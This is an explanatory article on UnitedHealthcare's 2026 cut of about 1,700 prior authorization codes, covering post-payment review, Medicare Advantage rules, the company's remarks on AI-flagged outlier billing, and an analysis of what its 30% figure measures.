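# UnitedHealthcare's 2026 cut in prior authorization and its use of AI to flag unusual billing

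## How a health insurer checks care before and after it is given

Prior authorization is a health insurer's requirement that it approve a service before the patient receives it, as a condition of paying for it. American insurers use it to control costs and to prevent unnecessary care. Graham and Schmidt (2025), in *Prior Authorization in Medicare Advantage*, credit it with reducing duplicate, low-value and even harmful treatment, and they also hold it responsible for delays and denials of care that patients need. The other way to check care is to let it go ahead and examine the provider's bill afterwards. (A provider is any doctor, clinic, hospital or supplier that treats patients and bills the insurer.)

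UnitedHealthcare is the largest health insurer in the United States, according to RISE Health's *UnitedHealthcare to cut prior authorization requirements for 30% of services*. Its parent, UnitedHealth Group, also owns Optum, which runs clinics, manages drug benefits and sells data and claims-review services to insurers. On 5 May 2026, UnitedHealthcare (2026) announced it would drop 30% of its remaining prior authorizations by the end of the year, including those for some diagnostic tests such as echocardiograms.

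The company sells or runs several kinds of plan, and the rules on checking care differ between them. Employer plans cover workers and their families. In some, the insurer carries the financial risk; in others, the employer pays the medical bills and hires the insurer to administer the plan. Individual exchange plans are policies that people buy for themselves on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Medicaid covers people with low incomes, and many states pay private insurers to run it. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the federal program for people over 65 and some disabled people. Traditional Medicare generally does not require prior authorization, whereas nearly all Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require it for some services, according to AARP.

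### An echocardiogram with prior authorization

Suppose a cardiologist suspects a leaking heart valve and orders an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. The order includes a diagnosis and a procedure code, a standard number for one service or item. The code is 93306 for a complete scan through the chest wall with blood-flow measurement. UnitedHealthcare's rules for commercial plans effective 1 September 2026 still required participating physicians to get approval before performing an echocardiogram in an office or outpatient clinic, except in emergency or urgent care (UnitedHealthcare, 2026).

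The cardiologist's staff send the request through the insurer's online portal, with the code, the diagnosis and any supporting notes. The insurer then decides whether the scan is medically necessary, meaning that it fits the patient's condition and accepted standards of care. Section 422.138 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*) allows a Medicare Advantage plan to use prior authorization for Medicare's basic benefits only to confirm a diagnosis or other medical criteria, or to establish medical necessity. If the plan wants to refuse on grounds of medical necessity, a physician or another health professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the decision.

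UnitedHealthcare says it answers prior authorization requests in under 24 hours on average and approves around 92% of them. These figures cover requests of every kind, so little can be inferred from them about echocardiograms. The legal limits are longer. Since January 2026 a Medicare Advantage plan has had seven calendar days to answer an ordinary request for a service that needs prior authorization, and 72 hours for an urgent one. Employer plans generally have 15 days for an ordinary request. In Medicaid the urgent limit is also 72 hours, and a state may allow up to 14 more days only with a justification such as missing documents, according to the National Health Law Program's *Prior Authorization and Medicaid* (2025).

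If the insurer refuses, the scan has not happened yet and there is no bill. The refusal mostly affects the patient, who must wait, go without the scan, or pay for it privately. The cardiologist loses a fee and some staff time.

The patient can appeal the refusal, or the cardiologist can do so on the patient's behalf. The Medicare Advantage rules in the Code of Federal Regulations define an appeal as any of the procedures for reviewing an adverse decision about care the member believes they are entitled to receive, or about what they must pay for it. If the plan upholds its refusal, the case goes to a reviewer independent of the plan, and it can continue to an administrative law judge and eventually a federal court.

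If the insurer approves the scan, the patient has it and the cardiologist sends in a claim, a bill that lists the procedure code and the diagnosis. The insurer matches the claim to the approval and pays its share. The patient still owes any deductible or copayment.

### The same echocardiogram without it

Once the requirement is gone, the cardiologist alone decides whether to do the scan, and can do it the same afternoon. The insurer learns of the scan when the claim arrives. A claim has less detail than a prior authorization request because it lists codes and usually leaves out the symptoms and earlier tests. Software can check that the patient was a member on the day of the scan and that the diagnosis plausibly fits the procedure. The insurer normally has to ask for the medical records to judge medical necessity properly.

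In prepayment review, the insurer checks the claim after the care is given but before paying, so the provider waits for the money. In post-payment review, the insurer pays first and checks later. If it then concludes that it should not have paid, it can take the money back (recoupment) by demanding repayment or by deducting the sum from the provider's later payments.

Review after care is nothing new, but insurers have not traditionally relied on it for a planned scan. Telligen's *Review Timings* (2025), a guide from a company that reviews care for Mississippi's Medicaid program, lists scheduled outpatient imaging under review before care. Its examples of review after care include emergency surgery and an unexpected stay in intensive care, where nobody could reasonably have asked first. (There is also concurrent review, which takes place while a patient is in hospital or partway through a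 course of treatment. A scan that lasts under an hour leaves no room for it.)

Dropping prior authorization therefore does not guarantee payment. Care must still be medically necessary, and the insurer can still check this when it reviews the claim. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of both programs, confirmed this for Medicare Advantage in an April 2025 final rule, *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes* (2025). CMS explains there that plans may review medical necessity before, during or after a service, and that the same standards apply each time. In *UnitedHealthcare Is Dropping Prior Authorization for 1,700 Codes*, Terzo (2026) tells UnitedHealthcare's members that the company can still deny a claim after care is given.

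A refusal can also come much later. For claims from providers outside the network, *Medicare Advantage Determinations and Appeals* gives a limit of 30 days for paying a clean claim, one that needs no further information, and 60 days for the rest. Network providers' contracts with the insurer set their timetable. CMS treats post-payment review in Medicare Advantage as reopening an earlier decision, which section 405.980 of the regulations allows within one year for any reason, within four years for good cause, and at any time if there is reliable evidence of fraud.

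Once care has been given, the cost of a refusal falls on the provider. The cardiologist has already paid the technician and used the machine. In Medicare Advantage, a member who saw a network provider generally owes nothing extra, because the provider's contract rules out billing the member for what the plan declines to pay. Patients who go outside the network have weaker protection. For most patients, a refusal after care therefore does much less direct harm than a refusal before it, though providers who expect such refusals may become more reluctant to order tests.

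The process for contesting the decision also changes. CMS separates coverage decisions, which plans make before or during care, from payment decisions, which they make afterward. A member can appeal a coverage denial through the public system described above. A network provider cannot use that system once the plan has ruled on its claim and the outcome cannot lower what the member owes. The cardiologist has to use whatever dispute process the contract with the insurer provides. A provider outside the network can still use the public system but must give up any right to bill the patient. For network providers, replacing approval before care with review afterward therefore moves disputes about medical necessity from independent reviewers and judges to processes set by private contracts.

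### Rules that resemble prior authorization

Some other requirements look like prior authorization from the patient's side and do not disappear with it.

Advance notification means the provider tells the insurer about planned care. In its September list, UnitedHealthcare required notification for congenital heart disease surgery but only encouraged it for diagnostic colonoscopies. Screening colonoscopies fell outside the notification process, but the company still reviewed whether a hospital outpatient department was the right place for them. In practice, the distinction between notification and prior authorization is unclear, because providers use one tool for both and several entries on the list combine them as "notification/prior authorization".

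In some Medicare Advantage plans, patients may need a referral from a primary care provider in the network for certain services, according to UnitedHealthcare's list for August (UnitedHealthcare, 2026). UnitedHealthcare also warns in the list that doctors who contract through a medical group to which it has delegated these decisions must follow the group's own protocols. A change to UnitedHealthcare's list may therefore not affect those doctors' patients.

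A plan's coverage policy determines whether it pays for a kind of service and on what conditions. For example, some UnitedHealthcare plans do not cover weight-loss surgery in certain situations, and for plans that do, the company requires patients to use a hospital it has designated as a center of excellence. Both rules would still apply if the company removed prior authorization.

### What an approval is worth later

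Under paragraph (c) of section 422.138, a Medicare Advantage plan that has approved a service in advance may not later deny coverage for lack of medical necessity. It may reopen the decision only for good cause or where there is reliable evidence of fraud or similar fault. According to *Medicare Advantage Plan prior auths*, a guide for medical suppliers, good cause requires either an obvious error in the original decision or new and material evidence that the plan did not have when it decided and that would have led to a different answer.

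CMS adopted this protection in 2023 and extended it in 2025 to approvals that a plan gives while care is under way, reasoning that patients and providers rely on those just as they rely on prior authorization. A plan also can no longer treat clinical information that emerges after it approves a hospital admission as good cause for reopening the approval. The only remaining grounds are "obvious error or fraud", according to a CMS fact sheet (2025). The concern is that a sensible admission can look wasteful in hindsight if the patient turns out to have had nothing serious. The same is true of an echocardiogram that comes back normal.

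The protection concerns medical necessity, so it doesn't oblige a plan to pay a claim with the wrong code or to pay twice for one scan. It also doesn't cover approvals that a plan gives after the care has ended but before a claim arrives. One commenter asked CMS to include them, arguing that plans would otherwise have a reason to delay an approval until the patient had gone home. CMS replied that the request was outside the rule's scope.

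If the plan approved an echocardiogram in advance, it cannot decide eight months later that the scan was unnecessary unless there is new evidence, an obvious error or fraud. If the plan required no approval and nobody asked for one, it can reopen the payment at eight months for any reason. Dropping the approval requirement therefore removes a protection that matters mostly to providers, since they would have to return the money.

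CMS states that Medicare Advantage members, and providers acting for them, have the right to request an advance decision whenever there is a question about whether the plan will cover a service, even if the plan does not require prior authorization for it. Paragraph (c) applies to any "pre-service determination", so an approval requested voluntarily binds the plan as firmly as one the plan required.

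The plan has 14 days to answer an ordinary optional request, twice as long as when prior authorization is compulsory. Missing the deadline legally counts as a refusal, which the member can appeal. Commenters complained to CMS that some plans decline to decide certain requests, and two of them wanted the duty to answer spelled out. CMS considered the existing rules sufficient and did not add to them. It seems unlikely that many cardiologists will file an optional request for a routine scan, but for an expensive procedure it may be worth the wait.

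### Employer, exchange and Medicaid plans

Section 422.138 applies only to Medicare Advantage. In other plans, an approval often gives less assurance of payment, depending on the plan's terms, the provider's contract and state law. Employer plans can state that prior authorization does not guarantee payment, and can reserve the right to consider information that surfaces later. Ambetter Health, another insurer, warns providers in its Ohio exchange plan that payment depends on the patient's eligibility on the day of service, even if the care was authorized. If a patient's coverage lapsed the week before the scan, the insurer could refuse to pay the cardiologist despite having approved it.

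Some states give providers more protection. In California, a health plan that has authorized a treatment cannot withdraw the authorization once the provider has delivered the care in good faith, even if the plan later finds that it was mistaken about the patient's eligibility (Health and Safety Code, section 1371.8). State law also affects what an insurer checks. In its September list, UnitedHealthcare exempts Rhode Island's primary care providers from prior authorization for their normal work, and it does not review the site of service for many joint operations in Texas, Illinois and several other states. State insurance law mostly does not apply to self-funded employer plans, however, because the federal law on employee benefits (ERISA) overrides it. As a result, two people in the same city with UnitedHealthcare cards can have different rights if they work for different employers.

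eCFR's *Coverage and authorization of services* requires the Medicaid contract between a state and an insurer to specify the amount, duration and scope of each service. Much of the detail for network providers is in an administrative guide that the insurer revises. UnitedHealthcare published its 2026 edition on 1 January and gave providers already under contract 90 days to review the changes, according to UnitedHealthcare's *Your 2026 Provider Administrative Guide is ready* (2026).

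The right to ask in advance is also narrower outside Medicare Advantage. Under the federal claims rules for employer plans, a request counts as a pre-service claim, with a deadline for an answer and a right of appeal, only if the plan makes payment depend on advance approval. When an employer plan drops that condition for echocardiograms, the rules no longer require it to answer a coverage question about one beforehand, though the insurer may still choose to.

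## What UnitedHealthcare announced and what it has done since

In its press release of 5 May 2026, UnitedHealthcare said that by the end of the year it would stop requiring approval for echocardiograms and other diagnostic tests, select outpatient surgeries, and certain outpatient therapies and chiropractic care. It said it would post the full list for providers before the change took effect. Until then, people outside the company could not tell which surgeries or therapies were included.

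Tim Noel, UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, called prior authorization "an essential safeguard" that insurers should use only when it protects patients and improves care. He said dropping some of it would help patients get care when they need it and leave doctors more time to see them. The company added that only 2% of its medical services need prior authorization, and that it has fewer such requirements in Medicare Advantage than any other insurer. It didn't explain why it had picked these services over others.

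The release does not mention AI or any plan to check bills more closely after care. The technology it mentions is for prior authorization: tools for sending requests electronically and tracking them, and a standard form of submission that the company expects to allow more automation.

### Noel's account of AI

Noel brought up AI in an interview with The Wall Street Journal, which ran an article by Anna Wilde Mathews the same day. Quartz gives the most detailed account of the interview. Noel said the announcement reflected how AI-backed technology can change the financial side of health care. The company can analyze its data to flag outlier providers, whose billing differs markedly from that of comparable providers, and raise its concerns with them one-on-one instead of requiring approval for a whole category of procedures. Noel hoped patients and providers would find the result "a lot less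 abrasive" and said the company does not use AI to make decisions to deny care.

ConsumerAffairs' *UnitedHealthcare pledges to reduce some prior authorization requirements* gives a similar account but does not mention one-on-one contact. It reports that the company will "increasingly" use AI tools to identify providers whose billing or use of services looks unusual, and that executives stressed that AI would not deny claims automatically.

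ConsumerAffairs is probably not an independent source for any of this. The partisan blog Crooks and Liars (2026) reproduces what appears to be the opening of the Journal article, and ConsumerAffairs lists the affected services in the same order, while the press release uses a different one. Both also report a drop of nearly a third in the number of reviews, a figure that is not in the release.

It is unclear from these reports whether the system was already running in May. According to the passage on Crooks and Liars, the insurer "is using" AI-backed technology to reduce the need for reviews. KFF Health News' *UnitedHealth Group Says It Will Slash Pre-Authorizations By 30%* (2026), a summary of the Journal article, says it "will use" the technology. It is also unclear how much of the work AI does. Quartz attributes the flagging to "data analysis" and mentions AI only in the sentence before,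 while ConsumerAffairs reports that the AI tools find the providers.

The two statements about denials also differ. A company that avoids denying claims "automatically" could still let software recommend a denial to a human reviewer. Companies had given assurances like Noel's before. In October 2025 Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, wrote to Noel about insurers' use of AI. Blumenthal (2025) recalled that every company the subcommittee had investigated, including UnitedHealthcare, had consistently denied using AI to make final decisions about patients' care.

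Only some of the company's statements in May were commitments. The 30% cut has a size and a deadline, as does the goal of moving more than 70% of prior authorizations to the standard electronic process by the end of the year. Noel's remarks about outliers describe a way of working, and the reports of them give no start date, number of providers or definition of an outlier. Quartz reports his remark about denials in the present tense, so it describes current practice without making a promise about next year. ConsumerAffairs' version, which uses "would not", sounds more like a promise, but a narrower one.

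Even the company's firmest commitment, the 30% cut, is somewhat ambiguous. At the top of the release, the company says it is cutting 30% of the services that needed approval, but further down it says 30% of "remaining prior authorizations". The Journal, as quoted by Kobus-McAllister in *UnitedHealth Group to Reduce Prior Authorization Requirements for Faster Patient Care*, wrote about the number of reviews. Cutting 30% of the services could reduce the number of reviews by a quite different percentage, because a requirement for a common scan leads to many more reviews than one for a rare operation.

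### Earlier cuts and the 2025 pledge

UnitedHealthcare had made similar cuts before. The company says in *Streamlining the prior authorization process for a better health care experience* that it reduced the total volume of prior authorizations by nearly 20% in 2023, but Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealthcare to drop prior authorization requirements for 1,700 services* (2026) describes this as a 20% cut in the requirements of the commercial business alone. *Reducing Scope of Claims Subject to Prior Authorization* (2026), from the insurers' trade association AHIP, reports a further 10% reduction in 2025. Because the sources describe the 2023 cut differently, it would be a mistake to add these percentages together. In December 2025 the company told providers that it was dropping prior authorization for another 231 procedures in its employer and exchange plans, 196 of them in nuclear medicine,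 according to BenefitsPRO (2025).

Doctors had been asking for more than this for years. Insurers and provider groups agreed in 2018 that prior authorization needed reform. In 2025 Bruce Scott, then president of the American Medical Association (AMA), said in response to an earlier UnitedHealth promise that the burden had only grown and that doctors wanted specifics (Scott, in *AMA statement on UnitedHealth vow to ease prior authorization*). By then public anger at insurers had become much harder to ignore. A gunman had killed Brian Thompson, Noel's predecessor, in December 2024, and Healthcare Dive's *UnitedHealthcare cuts prior authorization from 1,700 codes* (2026) describes the killing as the start of a reckoning for insurers over their relations with patients and providers.

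The federal government then stepped in. On 23 June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, met insurers including UnitedHealthcare and announced an industry pledge. As CMS (2025) lists them, the insurers made six promises:

- to adopt a standard format for electronic requests
- to reduce the volume of services that need prior authorization by 1 January 2026
- to honor existing approvals when a patient changes insurer
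- to explain decisions and appeals more clearly
- to approve most requests in real time by 2027
- to have medical professionals review every clinical denial

The pledge was voluntary, and CMS's announcement included no figure for the promised reduction. CMS kept the option of regulating if it found the results inadequate.

### How insurers measured the 11% reduction

In April 2026 the insurers reported that they had eliminated 11% of prior authorizations, or 6.5 million requests. The reduction in Medicare Advantage was more than 15%.

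AHIP explains in a footnote that each insurer counted the procedure codes it had removed from its list as of 1 January 2026. Each insurer then calculated how many of its 2024 requests would have been unnecessary under the shorter list. The insurers reported these results themselves. If 6.5 million requests are 11% of the total, the total was about 59 million.

The 11% is therefore an estimate of how 2024 would have gone under the new rules. Bloomberg's *Health Insurers Pare Back Some Prior-Approval Requirements* (2026) gives the figure "holding everything else constant", but other things may have changed. If doctors order more of the services that still need approval, requests in 2026 could fall by less than 11%, or even rise. AHIP's footnote also covers only the codes that insurers removed and does not subtract any they added. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Health Plans Reduce Prior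 Authorization, Support Continuity of Care and Enhanced Consumer* (2026) states that prior authorization may still "be added to certain services" as clinical guidance changes. The figure also excludes Medicaid and self-funded employer plans, although CMS had presented the pledge as covering Medicaid.

Doctors seem to have noticed little difference. Bobby Mukkamala, Scott's successor at the AMA, responded to the 11% figure by saying that the burden remained high (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). In an AMA survey of 1,000 physicians published in May 2026, 95% said prior authorization can delay care. Physicians and their staff still spent an average of 13 hours a week on it.

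AHIP's document also shows that other insurers had already cut prior authorization for echocardiograms, UnitedHealthcare's best-known example. EmblemHealth had taken them off its list for 2026, and Humana had dropped requirements for some of them in 2024 and 2025.

### April 2026

UnitedHealthcare's 30% target was public three weeks before the press release. On 14 April, Dan Kueter, who runs its employer and individual business, told hospital executives that the business had cut its prior authorization requirements by 20% and was aiming for roughly another 30%. Becker's Hospital Review reported his remarks in *‘We want to be known as your best partner’* (2026). Kueter tied the new target to the June 2025 pledge and said the company wanted to limit prior authorization to where it was most useful, including where "care patterns are most aberrant".

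That is close to Noel's idea of an outlier, but Kueter saw unusual patterns of care as a reason to keep prior authorization, whereas Noel described analysis of unusual providers as a way to do without it. The two views are compatible if the company keeps approval for services where practice varies a lot and watches individual providers everywhere else. Kueter's remarks also make it less likely that AI was the original reason for the 30% cut, though better analysis may have made the company more comfortable with its size.

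On 20 April UnitedHealthcare (2026) said that by the fall it would exempt about 1,500 rural hospitals, and the practitioners associated with them, from most medical prior authorization. The exemption applies to all of the company's lines of business and includes every Critical Access Hospital, a federal category for small rural hospitals. UnitedHealthcare would also pay the same hospitals sooner. In a pilot that began in January, it had shortened the average wait for Medicare Advantage payments from just under 30 days to under 15.

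The company said it would protect quality and safety at these hospitals "through ongoing reviews" but did not explain what those reviews involve. Of its announcements that spring, this one comes closest to pairing the end of approval requirements with another check. A rural hospital would reasonably want to know whether the reviews cover its claims and whether they can lead to recoupment.

Four days later, UnitedHealthcare (2026) announced a standard format for electronic requests, one of the six promises in the pledge. It said the format would cover more than half of its prior authorization volume at first and over 70% by the end of the year. The format makes approval easier to request, but the company said its clinical policies and coverage decisions would stay the same.

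The company had several reasons to act that spring. Larry Levitt of KFF, a health policy research organization, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that all the major insurers were looking for ways to cut back or streamline prior authorization because of the backlash from patients and providers. Healthcare Dive adds that rising medical costs had reduced the parent company's insurance profits and that it was trying to restore its standing with investors. An insurer with rising medical costs has a reason to improve its reputation, but also to make sure that dropping approval requirements doesn't add to those costs.

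### From the May release to the October start

UnitedHealthcare (2026) gave the first details after the announcement on 29 May, when it said it would remove about two-thirds of its prior authorization requirements for members under 18 in its commercial and Medicaid plans by the end of the year. These removals count toward the 30% cut. The affected services include some imaging, sleep studies, routine outpatient tests and surgical procedures that the company consistently approves. Experimental treatments and specialty drugs still need approval, as does anything for which government rules require it.

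The company also waived approval for certain procedures at "leading comprehensive pediatric hospitals". It did not name the hospitals, disclose how many pediatric requirements it had, or say how many children the change would affect, as Becker's Payer Issues' *UnitedHealthcare to scale back pediatric prior auth requirements* pointed out. Without the starting number, outsiders cannot work out how many requirements two-thirds represents.

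In May, Oz announced that insurers, hospitals and health-records companies were forming a coalition to refine the approval process further, according to Axios' *Insurer reviews get an automation boost* (2026). In August, KFF analyzed the first prior authorization figures that insurers have had to publish and found that insurers had denied at least one in eight standard requests in 2025 across Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and the exchanges. UnitedHealthcare had the highest denial rate in Medicare Advantage, 17%. This could be consistent with the company's 92% approval rate, which covers all of its plans.

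On 1 September the company sent providers a memo, *Spend less time on approvals and more time with patients* (2026), with lists of about 1,700 procedure codes that would stop needing prior approval on 1 October. The company kept its promise to publish the list before the change took effect, and set the start date three months ahead of its deadline. The codes include joint injections, hernia repairs, biopsies and many genetic tests. The memo's stated reasons are less paperwork, fewer delays and more time with patients. It doesn't mention AI or closer attention to billing, though the chief executive had described flagging outlier providers as the alternative to blanket approvals.

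Company spokesperson Eric Hausman told Healthcare Dive that UnitedHealthcare had chosen the codes by focusing on services with good evidence that they work and consistently high approval rates. These criteria are enough to explain the choice without any AI. If an insurer approves nearly every request for a service, requiring approval saves it little money beyond what it saves by discouraging doctors from making requests.

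Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry, called the cut in prior authorization a publicity stunt in *PR STUNT* (2026). Zain Allison, a neurosurgeon in Denver, thought it was a step in the right direction, but in Becker's ASC Review's *Prior auth relief or window dressing?* he compared it to a shop that doubles its prices and then advertises 30% off.

UnitedHealthcare has also added to the list. In September, UnitedHealthcare (2026) announced a new prior authorization requirement for some vascular embolizations, procedures that block a blood vessel, starting 1 December. This addition is small compared with the 1,700 codes removed, but it makes the net reduction smaller than that number.

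It is too early to expect much evidence on how the October change is working. Claims take time to arrive, and the company would need a fair number of them to tell that a provider's billing had become unusual. A company review released in November does not provide that evidence either. According to Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*, the review found minor problems with how UnitedHealthcare develops the medical policies behind its approvals and denials, but did not examine how the company applies them.

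Noel made further promises to doctors at a health care conference in New York on 2 December. From 1 January 2027, UnitedHealthcare will change its coverage rules only twice a year, with 90 days' notice, and it plans to pay clinicians faster during 2027. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *UnitedHealthcare pledges fewer coverage changes, faster doctor payments in 2027* that a broader announcement will follow. Stable rules matter more to doctors when prior approval is no longer required, because the insurer may then apply the rules only after the care has been given.

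## What the 30 percent counts

UnitedHealthcare's 30% could refer to any of four things:

- services, meaning kinds of care, such as hernia repair or speech therapy
- procedure codes, several of which can belong to one service (a colonoscopy with a biopsy has a different code from one without)
- requirements, where a code counts once for every plan in which it needs approval
- review requests, meaning the number of times providers ask for approval

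The number of requests matters most to patients and doctors, because each one takes staff time and can delay care. The company has mostly talked about the other three.

UnitedHealthcare's May release switched between units when describing the 30% cut, but its September memo to providers settled on "30% of prior authorization requirements" (UnitedHealthcare, 2026). News outlets used other units. Healthcare Dive equated the 30% with roughly 1,700 codes. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare to nix prior auth on 1,700 services on Oct. 1* (2026) calls the codes services, and Becker's ASC's *UnitedHealthcare cuts prior auth by 30%* calls them "diagnostic codes", although many are for surgery.

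UnitedHealthcare's 2023 cut of almost 20% was a share of requests, or "overall prior authorization volume", according to Becker's ASC's *UnitedHealthcare to reduce prior authorization by 20%*. AHIP used the same unit for the industry's 11%. An insurer knows how many requests it received for each code, so UnitedHealthcare could presumably calculate the same figure for 2026. Until it publishes that figure, outsiders can't tell whether this year's 30% cut is bigger than the one in 2023.

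### How 30% of codes can be 5% or 50% of requests

Suppose an insurer requires approval for 100 codes and receives 30,000 requests a year. Thirty of the codes are for rare operations and get 50 requests each. Another 30 are for common scans and therapies and get 500 each. The other 40 codes account for the rest.

| Codes the insurer drops | Share of codes | Requests that disappear | Share of requests |
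|---|---|---|---|
| The 30 rare operations | 30% | 1,500 | 5% |
| The 30 common scans and therapies | 30% | 15,000 | 50% |

The insurer could announce a 30% cut in both cases. In the first, most doctors would hardly notice.

A 30% cut in requirements can also affect some plans more than others. Suppose the same insurer has three kinds of plan and requires approval for all 100 codes in each, which makes 300 requirements. It could remove 90 of them by no longer requiring approval for 30 codes in every plan, or for 90 codes in one kind of plan and none in the others. In the second case, the insurer could truthfully advertise that it dropped the requirement for 90 codes, though members of the other two kinds of plan would see no change.

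### Counting the October lists

UnitedHealthcare published a separate list for each kind of plan, all titled *CPT codes no longer requiring prior authorization* (2026). In each list, it tells providers to keep checking for "plan-specific exceptions", so a listed code may still need approval in some plans.

The Medicare Advantage document lists 70 different codes in two tables. The first table has all 70. The second, for dual special needs plans, which serve people who have both Medicare and Medicaid, repeats 66 of them. Healthcare Dive's figure of about 120 is hard to explain, since adding the two tables gives 136. Terzo reports that the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which represents patients, also counted about 70 on the general list, and that further codes apply only to the dual plans. The second table has no such codes. It leaves out four codes from the first table, which cover treatment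 for swallowing problems and three kinds of chiropractic manipulation. The dual plans either still require approval for those four or never did.

The UnitedHealthcare list for commercial plans has 812 codes, in line with Healthcare Dive's "more than 800". Only 23 of the 70 codes on the Medicare list are also on the commercial list, so the two lists together have about 860 different codes.

The number of Medicaid codes varies by state. Healthcare Dive reports a range from three in Washington, D.C. to more than 600 in Texas, but the Texas figure is almost certainly a mistake. UnitedHealthcare's Medicaid document lists the same 149 Texas codes four times, which makes 596 entries. North Carolina does have several hundred codes. Together, the commercial, Medicare and Medicaid lists contain about 1,250 distinct codes.

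The other two lists in the announcement cover exchange plans and Oxford, a UnitedHealthcare brand sold mostly around New York. Healthcare Dive counted about 940 codes on the exchange list and 1,400 on the Oxford list. To bring the total to 1,700 different codes, these two would have to add about 450 that are on none of the other lists. That is quite possible with lists this long, but less likely if the Oxford document also repeats its codes.

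The number could also come from adding the commercial and exchange lists, which total about 1,750 if codes on both count twice. In that case "1,700 codes" would be a count of requirements in two kinds of plan, and the number of different codes would be much lower.

Wendell Potter, the former insurance executive, estimated in September in the newsletter Health Care un-covered that the real number of dropped codes was 800 to 1,000. The commercial and Medicare lists together fall within that range, but adding the Medicaid lists brings the total above it. Potter's estimate is too low if it is meant to include every code that UnitedHealthcare dropped anywhere. It may be closer to the number of codes that matter to a large share of members, because many of the extra Medicaid codes come from a single state.

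### Thirty percent of what total?

If 1,700 codes are 30% of the total, the total is about 5,700, which seems too high for a list of different codes. Researchers from Stanford, Georgetown and UnitedHealth Group compared the prior authorization lists of four large insurers, including UnitedHealthcare, in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The lists ranged from 1,162 codes at Aetna to 3,048 at Humana, according to a news report that the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted. If UnitedHealthcare's list had at most 3,048 codes, 1,700 would be at least 56% of it, and the company would have had good reason to advertise a cut of more than half.

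The most likely explanation is that the 30% is a share of requirements, as the memo says, with a code counted once per plan. The number removed should then be counted the same way, but the commercial, exchange, Medicare and Oxford lists alone have about 3,200 entries, which would imply a starting total of more than 10,000. The 1,700 and the 30% may come from different calculations, and news reports may have put the two figures together. The study may also have looked at only one kind of plan for each insurer, in which case UnitedHealthcare's full list could be longer than 3,048.

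None of the lists gives the number of codes that needed approval before October. A reader could estimate it by counting the codes, plan by plan, in the full lists of requirements that the company published for providers before and after the change.

### What came off the lists

Most of the commercial list is routine outpatient care. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Physicians question UHC's 30% prior authorization cut* highlights skin lesion removal, fracture treatment, joint injections, colonoscopies, endoscopies, biopsies and hernia repairs. Becker's ASC reports that physician groups were cautiously positive, and that the American College of Gastroenterology counted several "notable wins" for its members.

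Some codes on the commercial list, such as placing a needle in a vein or inserting a simple bladder catheter, are so basic that an insurer is unlikely to review whether the patient needs them. UnitedHealthcare had probably been checking where the treatment took place, since a hospital outpatient department usually charges more than a doctor's office. Becker's Physician Leadership confirms that the company is dropping this kind of review for screening colonoscopies and certain endoscopies in hospitals. This saves doctors time, though the requirement was narrower than "prior authorization for colonoscopies" suggests.

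Other parts of the list cover care that few people need. More than 80 of the 812 commercial codes, about a tenth, are for artificial limbs and their parts. The Medicare list includes repairing a nasal passage blocked since birth, correcting an extra toe and supplying a hospital-grade crib for a child, although Medicare mainly covers people over 65. Ten of the 70 Medicare codes are for rebuilding bones of the skull and face or for the tissue expanders that surgeons use in reconstruction. Requests for these must be very rare in Medicare Advantage.

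This supports another of Potter's criticisms, summarized by Terzo, that many of the codes were for services that patients seldom used and the company already approved. UnitedHealthcare has partly conceded that it already approved them, since high approval rates were one of its criteria for choosing the codes, but its spokesperson did not address how often doctors request them. Potter's description does not fit the whole list, however, which includes colonoscopies, joint injections, speech therapy and chiropractic care. These services are common, and a few such codes could easily account for more requests than hundreds of rare ones.

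The company's other criterion was good evidence that the service works. The genetic tests fit this poorly. The commercial list has about 30 genetic and other molecular tests, including one that measures the activity of 18 genes to estimate a person's longevity and risk of death. Related tests on the list are for mood disorders, stress disorders and suicidal thoughts. The company probably doesn't consider all of these well proven. It may have dropped the approval requirement because it receives few requests for them. It may also not cover some of them, in which case the only effect of the change is that the laboratory learns after running the test, rather than before, that the company won't pay.

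Echocardiograms, the only test the May release named as an example, are not on the October lists for commercial, Medicare or Medicaid plans. Those lists therefore did not remove the prior authorization requirement for echocardiograms for most of UnitedHealthcare's members. Echocardiograms could be on the exchange or Oxford list, or UnitedHealthcare could drop the requirement separately, since it gave itself until the end of the year.

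Chiropractic care and speech therapy are on the Medicare list but not the commercial one. The benefit to a patient therefore depends heavily on the plan. Someone with employer coverage may no longer need approval for a hernia repair, which is not on the Medicare list, while a retiree with a Medicare Advantage plan may no longer need it to see a chiropractor.

### What still needs approval

Neither the commercial nor the Medicare list has codes beginning with J, which providers use to bill for most injected or infused drugs. These drugs include many of the most expensive treatments, such as infused cancer drugs. This matches the cut for children, in which UnitedHealthcare (2026) kept specialty drugs under review as care of "higher clinical complexity or variability".

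The other large group is post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, whether in a nursing facility, in a rehabilitation hospital or at home. LeadingAge (2026), an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, reviewed the lists and found that few codes would help nursing facilities or home health agencies. It identified three codes for speech and swallowing therapy, and some home equipment such as patient lifts and hospital beds.

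Post-acute care also shows why the number of codes is a poor guide to the number of requests. LeadingAge's members reported that a typical nursing facility stay needs two to five more authorizations after the first, because the insurer approves the stay a few days at a time. By comparison, a hernia repair needs one authorization. An insurer could remove hundreds of surgical codes and still receive most of its requests from a few kinds of care that need repeated approval, such as nursing facility stays.

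UnitedHealthcare has also refused post-acute care more often than other care. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to the company in July that it had denied 12.6% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2022. Rigney's *Opening the Black Box of Prior Authorization*, a study of insurers' filings for the think tank FREOPP, gives the 2019 rate as 1.4%. The denial rate for all post-acute care rose from 8.7% to 22.7% over the same years. These figures are several years old and may have changed, but they suggest that the October cut did not cover the type of care patients were most likely to be refused, as one would expect if the company selected codes by their approval rates.

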